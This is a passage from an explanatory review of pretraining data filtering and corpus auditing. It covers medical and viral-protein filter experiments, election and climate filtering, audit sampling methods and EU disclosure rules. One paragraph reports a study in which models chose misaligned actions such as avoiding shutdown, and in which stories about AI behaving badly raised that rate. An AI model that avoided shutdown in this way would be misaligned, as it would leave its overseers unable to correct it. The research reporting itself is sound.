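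A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600 features. Neighbouring tokens then counted if they activated at least one, so the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". A 224-million-parameter classifier learned from these labels and was then run on the corpus. It used the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term.

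Rathi and Radford filtered the flagged tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps a medical token in the context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal masks the loss and also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original token.

In tests with 521-million-parameter models, the researchers filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same drop in performance on medicine, filtering tokens reduced performance on biology less than filtering documents did. The document classifier had a higher F1 on its own test than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), but even a perfect label for a whole document can't separate the medical and non-medical parts of a page.

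The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The difference in performance is smaller than these ratios suggest, because a model's error on text falls slowly as computation increases. If the error were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, it would be about 56% higher with 1/7,000 of the computation and about 19% higher with 1/30.

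The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not affect their scores in other subjects. The gap in medicine widened with scale because unfiltered models kept learning more medicine from extra training, while filtered models had little medical text to learn from. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

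*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is an independent comparison of the two kinds of filter. Its document filter removed 20% of tokens, and its token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the models' error on exam answers compared with no filtering, so a higher number means more knowledge lost.

| Parameters | Filter | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
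|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Tokens | +0.16 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 521 million | Documents | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 521 million | Tokens | +0.12 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1.03 billion | Tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

Token filtering roughly doubled the damage to both medicine and biology. In every row, biology lost between a quarter and two fifths as much as medicine. At these settings, the token filter was stronger but not clearly more selective. This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared filters that did equal damage to medicine, but it suggests that either method will also harm a closely related subject.

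Some of the lost ability was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning (further training) on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest document-filtered model predicted other medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. By contrast, even after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still answered fewer hazard questions correctly than their unfiltered counterpart. The experiments differ in many ways, but part of the reason may be that a model can learn a field's vocabulary and style much faster than its facts.

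### Wrong answers instead of silence

A model without medical knowledge may answer medical questions incorrectly rather than decline them. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and asked them common health questions. The token-filtered models' answers scored at most a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model's. One answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria", and another fluently listed cancer and heart disease as causes of dry lips. A chatbot trained without election text might similarly invent a voter registration deadline.

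Developers can train such a model to refuse questions on the missing topic. After identical refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while still answering ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Removing all election text might therefore make it harder to train a chatbot that explains how to register to vote but declines to compare candidates.

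### How much bad labels matter

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, though each further increase mattered less. Lowering the threshold could compensate, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and still leaves enough other text for a large model to learn from. But the lower threshold also made the models worse in all areas.

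Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels made only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels outperformed the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did not. A team with a small budget could therefore label whole documents by topic and still filter individual tokens.

Random label flips probably underestimate the effect of a real filter's errors on civic topics, because a real filter may miss more election text from one political side than from the other. Measuring only medical knowledge could not reveal this imbalance.

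### Viral proteins

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) avoids most of the labelling problem by studying models trained on proteins instead of text. These models learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A public database records which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could exclude viral proteins without a text classifier.

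The protein models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the database entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins, but left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations fell by 0.124.

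In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but did only 1.6 times as much damage. Much of the damage came from removing one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. When the researchers removed only some viral families, performance on the others hardly changed. A filter can evidently reduce performance on one group of data without much affecting the others if a model learns little about one group from training on another.

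Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. Training only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins also recovered some of it. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes are uncertain.

### Can removing a topic shift a model's stance?

None of these experiments measures opinions, and *Deep Ignorance* gives a possible reason to expect different results for them. It suggests that filtering may work well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. It cites two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

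*Alignment Pretraining* offers the closest analogue for how removing a topic affects a model's stance. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about AI, then asked them to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One action in each pair was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers or users would want, for example by avoiding a shutdown. On questions based on articles, the model trained with text about AI chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained without it did so 31% of the time. On questions based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

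Adding text had a larger effect. When about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, the rates fell to 9% and 6%, even though the ordinary text about AI remained. Stories about AI behaving badly raised the first rate to 51% and left the second unchanged. Removing a topic can change how a model behaves when the topic comes up, but a modest amount of one-sided text can change it more. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's preference was weak and may have been easy to change.

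Some experiments have added political text instead of removing it. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes further training of two older models on left-leaning and right-leaning news and social media. The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text, mostly by small amounts. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved one model from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale of social values.

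*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's Grok, then had each version debate simulated users. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more likely to adopt the views of left-leaning users, while the Grokipedia version was more likely to adopt those of right-leaning users. These experiments add causal evidence to the correlation that *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found between the political stances of corpora and models.

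The closest work on climate, *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024), trained finished models on false climate claims and then tried to reverse the effect. It could change a model's climate answers while the model continued to perform well on other subjects. This suggests that later training can target climate answers fairly precisely, but it doesn't show what a model would be like if it had never seen climate text.

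### Why elections and climate would be harder to remove

The rule in *Deep Ignorance* depends on the distinctive vocabulary of hazardous biology. "Absentee ballot" would probably pass a similar test for election terms. "Vote", "candidate" and "campaign" might not, because juries, employers and charities use them too. A word list would therefore work less well for elections than for hazardous biology, and it would also work less well for climate pages like the drought report.

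Political text is also much more common. At the 7.9% share found with WebOrganizer, 500 billion tokens would include about 40 billion tokens of political text. A filter with the one-in-five miss rate of Olmo 3's topic classifier would leave about 8 billion of them, which is about twice the size of the ClimateGPT corpus and plenty for a model to learn from.

Some facts about a filtered topic also appear in many other kinds of text. Biographies, court rulings, histories and film reviews mention the winner of a presidential election, so a model would probably learn who won despite the filter. A county's polling hours may appear on only one or two pages. An election filter would therefore probably remove local details before famous results.

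A model might also work out part of a missing topic from neighbouring subjects. Chemistry lessons explain that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and insurers publish figures on flood losses. The separate viral families in the protein study are a poor guide to elections and climate. Medicine and biology are probably a better guide because they share concepts and vocabulary, and in that case the neighbouring subject also lost a good deal. The neighbours of elections include constitutional law, local government and modern history, and those of climate include energy, farming and insurance.

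Missing civic knowledge would also be easier to restore than dangerous knowledge. The makers of the hazard dataset and exam in *Deep Ignorance* reported spending over $200,000 on them, and getting good data could be a serious obstacle for anyone trying to restore dangerous knowledge. News archives and election laws, however, are freely available in many countries. Excluding a topic from training data would be a stronger tool for a censor, as in Ball and Hackemann's argument, if the same government also controlled what users can search for.

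### A direct test

Several groups could afford to run the missing experiment. It would need at least four versions of one corpus:

- The first keeps everything.
- The second excludes election text.
- The third excludes the same amount of unrelated text, drawn from the same mix of news, official pages and forums.
- The fourth excludes election text from one side only.

The third version is important because an election filter removes a lot of news, and losing news could by itself make a model worse. Comparing it with the second version would separate that effect from the effect of losing text about elections. The fourth would show how far a lopsided filter can move a model's opinions, ideally with one version for each side. Replacement text should bring every filtered version back to the same number of tokens.

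Each model should be trained at least three times, since single runs in *Deep Ignorance* differed by seven points on a test that had little to do with biology. At the model size used in that paper, one run takes about 15,600 GPU-hours, so twelve runs would take about 187,000. That is slightly less than Yandex would have needed to run its larger classifier over its whole corpus. Smaller models would need much less compute, and training models of several sizes would show whether the effect grows with scale.

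Researchers could measure lost facts by asking each model about well-known election results and obscure local rules, and counting how often each answer appears in the unfiltered corpus. Questions on law and history would measure the damage to related subjects. Researchers could test the ability to discuss elections by giving every model the same articles and asking it to summarise them, explain a voting system or find a contradiction. If the model trained without election text did as well as the others on these tasks, it would still understand elections despite having lost facts about them.

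To measure stance, the researchers would need to ask policy questions in several wordings, including pairs in which agreeing expresses opposite positions, because a model that knows less may agree more often. They should repeat these questions after training the models as chat assistants, since that training could hide or reverse an earlier difference. They would also need to label the stance of the election text that each filter missed. If the model trained on election-filtered data moved to the left and most of the missed text was left-leaning, uneven filtering would be a likely cause. A climate version could use the same design, with energy and weather text in place of law and history.

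## How to audit what a filtered corpus lacks

Yandex looked for gaps in its training data by starting from questions a model should be able to answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes how the team compared a small model that could search the web with a larger one that could not. The small model did much better on short factual questions, so the answers were available online. Either the larger model had failed to learn them from its training text, or that text didn't contain them.

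To find out which, the team retrieved useful pages for the questions and confirmed that training on them raised factual scores. It then checked how far the pages had got through the pipeline.

| What had happened to the useful page | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| It was in the final corpus | 35% |
| It was in the raw corpus, but a later filter discarded it | 24% |
| It had never been in the raw corpus | 41% |

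Someone who has only the final corpus can't tell a discarded page from one that was never collected, but the two need different remedies. Of every 100 useful pages, 59 reached the filters and 35 passed them. Perfect filters would have raised coverage from 35% to 59%. Collecting every useful page would also have raised it to about 59%, if the existing filters kept the new pages at the same rate as the old ones. To reach 90%, collection and filtering would each have to keep about 95% of the useful pages available to them. Yandex worked on both stages, first doubling the raw corpus, which took a lot of extra processing and storage, and then building its high-recall cascade of classifiers.

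A page missing from the raw corpus may still have been crawled. Yandex draws its training data from pages its search engine has collected, and the team attributes some of the losses to its initial choice of sources. A developer who starts from Common Crawl could check whether a missing page was crawled by looking up its address in Common Crawl's public index.

The audit counts pages, so it can misrepresent which facts the corpus contains. If five pages give a novelist's birthplace and the corpus contains one of them, coverage is 20%, but the corpus still has the fact. A page can also be counted as present when the fact is missing. The polling notice's URL might appear in the corpus even though the extractor has lost the table of opening hours. An auditor should therefore search the surviving text for the answer as well as checking for the URL.

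The choice of questions also limits what an audit like this can find. Yandex's factual tests concentrate on facts that don't change, and draw on users' queries and on encyclopaedia articles that often appear in its search results, so they are unlikely to reveal a shortage of pages on a minor party or last year's polling hours. The percentages also don't show whether the filters were right to discard the other pages they removed.

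Finally, a model may fail to learn a fact even when the corpus contains it. When Yandex added its new factual pages to a much larger training mix, long training runs didn't bring the expected gains. The team thinks each useful fact had become too small a share of the text. Results improved after the team used a language model to rewrite about 30% of the factual pages in different forms, so that the same facts appeared more often in training.

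### When a chatbot can search the web

The success of the small model with search suggests that an audit may be unnecessary, because gaps in a chatbot's training data may not matter if it can look up what it doesn't know. The tests with abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that this is true for short questions.

Search is weaker for questions that combine several facts. Explaining how a new voting system changed the balance between two parties requires the old rules, the new rules and at least two sets of results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* points out that each extra search takes time and can bring in irrelevant text, and that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to write good search queries.

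The team also measured how much irrelevant text can harm a model's accuracy by asking factual questions with and without documents on a related subject that didn't contain the answer. In a model that had learned from long-document training to rely on the supplied text, the documents lowered accuracy by 30% to 40%. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the loss to 10%, so developers can fix much of this problem. They can't fix it when a page is missing from both the training corpus and the search engine's index, which may well be true of a county notice that crawlers seldom visit.

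### Reading a sample of the removed pages

A coverage audit starts with pages already known to be useful, so it can miss losses that nobody thought to check for. To find those, people have to read a random sample of what the filter removed.

A developer who can't keep the whole removed set can save a random sample of it as the filter runs. Reservoir sampling is a suitable method, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used it to draw documents from pretraining corpora. To save 10,000 removed pages, a program stores the first 10,000 that arrive. It then stores the k-th page with probability 10,000/k, replacing a randomly chosen page from the sample. Every removed page has the same chance of being in the final sample, even if the total isn't known in advance. Keeping a separate sample for each step of the pipeline would also show which step removed what.

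The readers should see whole pages, unlike the two students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, who judged single sentences. It also helps to mix in some pages that the filter kept, without telling the readers which are which, because readers who know that a filter rejected a page may look for reasons to agree with it.

The error rate is more subjective when readers disagree, and how much they disagree depends on the question. Two annotators who labelled political positions for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* agreed closely on environmental protection and migration, but had a kappa of only 0.54 on foreign policy and 0.48 on financial policy. Whether a page concerns a public election is probably easier to settle than any of these.

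Some disagreements come from faults in the instructions, and readers can resolve them. For its tests of medical and legal knowledge, Yandex had a second expert answer each question without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third expert review any differences. This corrected about 20% of the original questions or answers, often because the wording was ambiguous or left out a condition. In a filter audit, two people could judge every page independently, and a third could settle differences. If the remaining disagreements are differences of opinion, the auditor can calculate the error rate under each reader's judgments and publish the range.

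### Comparing removal rates between sides

A filter can have a low average error rate and still treat two political sides differently. To check for this, an auditor could take 1,000 pages about campaigns, swap only the names of the two main parties and their candidates, and run the filter on both versions. Most pairs would probably get the same result. Suppose the filter removes only the original in 60 pairs and only the swapped version in 30. If it treated the names equally, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand such audits.

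Swapping names can produce nonsense, such as a Republican sponsor for a bill that only Democrats supported. It also can't detect a filter that responds to each side's vocabulary, as a filter for the phrase "election integrity" might. To detect that kind of filter, the auditor needs real pages from each side, taken from the corpus before filtering and matched on features such as length and type of website.

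The filter in the earlier example caught 95% of side A's election pages and 80% of side B's. A sample of 200 pages per side would measure that gap of 15 percentage points to within about 6 points. Measuring a smaller gap, such as the one between error rates of 5% and 6%, to within one point would take about 4,000 pages per side.

Matching can also hide the fact that one side loses more of its text. If that side publishes mostly on blogs and the filter removes a larger share of blogs than of newspapers, comparing blogs with blogs and newspapers with newspapers may show no gap. The auditor should therefore report the unmatched rates, which measure the loss, along with the matched rates, which help explain it.

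### Searching an indexed corpus

A random sample will almost never contain a particular page. If an auditor draws a million pages from a crawl of 2.2 billion, the chance of getting one county's polling notice is about one in 2,200. To find out whether the corpus contains the notice, the auditor has to search all of it.

*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes such a search for about 1.5 terabytes of Italian, German, Swiss German and French text from FineWeb-2. The team used Elasticsearch, a search engine that anyone can run on their own data. It builds an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Indexing the 634 gigabytes of German took nearly eight hours. The French text was smaller but took about 15 hours because the team had divided its index into too few parts. On the three large indexes, ordinary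 searches took 0.04 to 0.19 seconds on average, and searches that allow for misspellings took 1.2 to 3.5 seconds.

The type of search can change the results as much as the choice of keywords does in a filter. A basic search for "climate change" returns any document that contains a form of either word, so it would include a notice about a change of address. A phrase search requires the words to be adjacent and in order, but if the user allows a gap, it might also match "climate action and change". An exact search for "climate" excludes "climatic", and a search that tolerates misspellings may return "climax".

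Counting hits doesn't reveal which side the documents take. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched an English corpus for the phrase "vaccines cause autism", and the top five results included a page arguing that they do, a page answering "No" and a report of a court ruling that found no evidence for the claim. An auditor who searched for "stolen election" would have to read the results before drawing any conclusion about political balance. The counts may also be incomplete, because Elasticsearch normally stops counting at 10,000 hits.

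A follow-up, *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open family of Swiss language models. The resulting index is about twice the size of the largest earlier full-text index of training data. The team had access to a national supercomputer, so a small organisation might struggle to repeat the work, but many auditors can share an index once it exists.

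To learn why a page is missing, an auditor needs an index of the corpus from before filtering as well as after. A page that appears only in the first index may have been removed for a good reason. Apertus's training data, for example, excludes websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. An audit should count these pages separately, because their publishers chose to withhold them.

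### Comparing websites before and after filtering

Web addresses alone can show a good deal about what a pipeline removes, and they take up far less space than text. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) introduces two datasets for this purpose. One gives statistics on web domains in 96 Common Crawl snapshots before any filtering. The other lists the addresses in three filtered corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and the multilingual CulturaX).

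An auditor could calculate what share of pages from each kind of site survives filtering. If a crawl contains 40,000 pages from county election offices and the filtered corpus contains 800, then 2% survived. If 10% of all pages survived, the rate for election offices was a fifth of the overall rate. The auditor would have to use the same snapshots as the developer and treat repeated captures of a page the same way, or the two counts wouldn't be comparable.

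Comparing domain counts before and after filtering doesn't show which filter removed the pages, which could be a length rule or the removal of near-copies. It also works poorly for sites that cover many subjects, since a newspaper could lose all its election coverage and still keep most of its pages. Domain counts are best for deciding which sites to examine more closely.

No neutral reference exists for what a corpus should contain. Common Crawl reflects which pages its crawler collects, Wikipedia reflects its editors' interests, and Yandex's questions reflect what its users search for. A finding that a corpus has "too little" about local elections therefore depends on someone's view of how much is enough.

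Auditors can measure what a filter changed without deciding what the right amount is. For example, they might find that a pipeline kept 2% of election-office pages and 10% of other pages. To check coverage, they can compare the corpus with a reference that is complete within stated limits, such as a list of every election held in ten countries in one year. They can then repeat the comparison with a second reference and be more confident in any gap that appears with both.

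### An audit of an election filter

An audit of an exclusion filter has to cover both the unrelated pages it removed and the election pages it left behind. Imagine a filter that has removed four million pages from a corpus of one billion, using the broad definition of public elections from the earlier examples. The developer believes that about 5% of the removed pages are mistakes, such as reports of shareholder votes. The number of pages to read in a simple random sample is

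n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the auditor must read 1,825 pages. The number would be almost the same if the filter had removed 400 million pages. A margin of two points would take only 456 pages, and a margin of half a point about 7,300.

The work is modest by the standards of pretraining. At two minutes a page, one person can read 1,825 pages in about 61 hours, so two independent readings would take about three working weeks in total.

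The auditor will also want separate results by country, level of office, political position, language and genre (such as news, official notices and forum posts). Sampling every combination separately would be impractical. Ten countries, four levels of office, three political positions, five languages and six genres make 3,600 combinations, and reading 1,825 pages for each would mean about 6.6 million pages. The auditor can instead divide the sample by the one or two features most likely to affect the filter, and record the others for each page.

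A language model can first sort a random sample of the removed pages into groups, and the auditor then draws a smaller sample from each group for people to read. Labeling 100,000 pages would take about 20 hours on one GPU at the speed of Essential AI's teacher model. The table gives invented results for an audit that divides pages by language and genre.

| Group | Pages removed | Pages read | Mistakes found | Error rate |
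|---|---|---|---|---|
| English official pages | 400,000 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| English news | 2,000,000 | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| English blogs and forums | 1,200,000 | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| Pages in other languages | 400,000 | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Dividing all the mistakes by all the pages read gives 7.1%, which is too high because the audit read extra pages from the smaller groups. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the removed pages gives 5.5%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. The developer's estimate was about right overall, but the filter was wrong on one in five of the removed pages in other languages. Those pages make up a tenth of all removed pages and more than a third of the mistakes.

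Readers' errors can matter more than sample size. If 5% of the filter's removals are mistakes, and readers recognise 90% of those mistakes but also wrongly count 3% of the correct removals as mistakes, they will report an error rate of about 7.4%. The auditor can estimate the readers' error rates from pages that a panel has discussed and agreed on, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The election pages that the filter missed are harder to find. If the corpus started with five million election pages and the filter caught 3.8 million, the other 1.2 million remain among 996 million other pages, and a random sample of 1,825 would contain about two. The auditor can start with the remaining pages that include an election term. If there are 10 million of these and one in ten is about elections, reading 1,500 of them would give an estimate of one million missed pages, with a margin of about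 150,000.

That leaves 986 million pages with no election term. If the auditor reads 1,500 of them at random and finds nothing about elections, there could still be almost two million election pages among them. Reading more random pages would lower that upper limit slowly, so it is better to look for particular pages that ought to have been removed.

A coverage audit can also check whether an exclusion filter removed the pages it was meant to remove. The auditor draws a random sample of, say, 300 elections from official calendars, stratified by country and level of office, and for each election finds the official result, a local news report and a page from each main party. Tracing these pages through the pipeline shows how many were never collected, how many an earlier step removed, and how many reached the election filter and were kept. Any page that remains in the final corpus counts as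 a failure. If nearly all the national results are gone but half the village council results remain, the filter has probably learned to recognise mainly the most famous elections.

To compare how the filter treats political sides, the auditor can take the party pages that reached the filter and add others until each side has at least 200. The auditor shouldn't use the teacher model that trained the filter to find the added pages, because the test would then leave out whatever the teacher misses.

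### What to publish

Someone who wasn't involved in the audit should be able to check the results and repeat the work on another corpus. This would require the developer or auditor to publish:

- the written definition of the topic, the teacher's prompt, the threshold and the order of the filtering steps
- the number of pages before and after each step, by language, genre and web domain
- the error rate for each group, with its margin and the number of pages read
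- the readers' instructions and their separate labels, including disagreements
- the list of pages traced in the coverage audit, and the step at which each was lost

Publishing the removed pages would be more informative, but it can be dangerous. If a developer filters out text on biological weapons and then releases it, the developer has published a collection of the text it wanted to keep out of the model. A list of URLs would be nearly as useful to someone looking for that text. Election pages are less hazardous, but they can include voters' home addresses, threats against officials and false accusations against named people.

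Developers can limit access to text that may be private or hazardous and still publish statistics about it. Counts by group and error rates reveal no private information if the groups are large enough. Outside auditors could read the sampled pages on the developer's own computers and publish only their labels. Researchers already accept similar limits. For example, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used several word lists, including a large dictionary of slurs that is available only to research teams that request it, so they published the number of terms in it but not the terms. A developer could also offer a search tool that returns counts for election terms but no text, and block searches on hazardous subjects.

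### What the European Union asks for

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market by then. The summary must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires almost no information about removed data.

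The form's general section covers the training data "after pre-processing", so it describes what remains after filtering. For text, the provider chooses one of three sizes: less than a billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider also describes the types of content in general terms, such as press publications or official documents. The notice explicitly doesn't require providers to give the exact mix of sources.

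A section on illegal content requires providers to describe in general terms how they avoid or remove material that is illegal under EU law, for instance with keywords or classifiers. They don't have to report how many documents they removed or what the documents were about. The section excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. It would therefore usually not cover an election or climate filter, since text on these topics is rarely illegal.

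A provider might have to disclose a topical filter elsewhere on the form. If it used only part of a large public dataset, it must indicate its general approach to selecting that part. A company that ran a climate selection filter over a Common Crawl snapshot could presumably meet this requirement with one sentence.

Providers that crawl the web themselves must also list the top 10% of the domains they used, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Auditors could compare these lists with Hagar and Bandy's figures for the unfiltered web. However, a county election office's site is unlikely to have enough text to make the list, and the requirement doesn't apply to pages providers obtained through Common Crawl.

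By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found only five published summaries, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The EU couldn't yet penalise companies for failing to publish one.

The EU's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed some of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but it now enforces the duty to publish summaries. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

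The European Commission had said it might revise the form before enforcement began, but in May 2026 its website still offered the July 2025 version. That version has optional comment boxes where a provider could already report what its filters removed and how often they were wrong.
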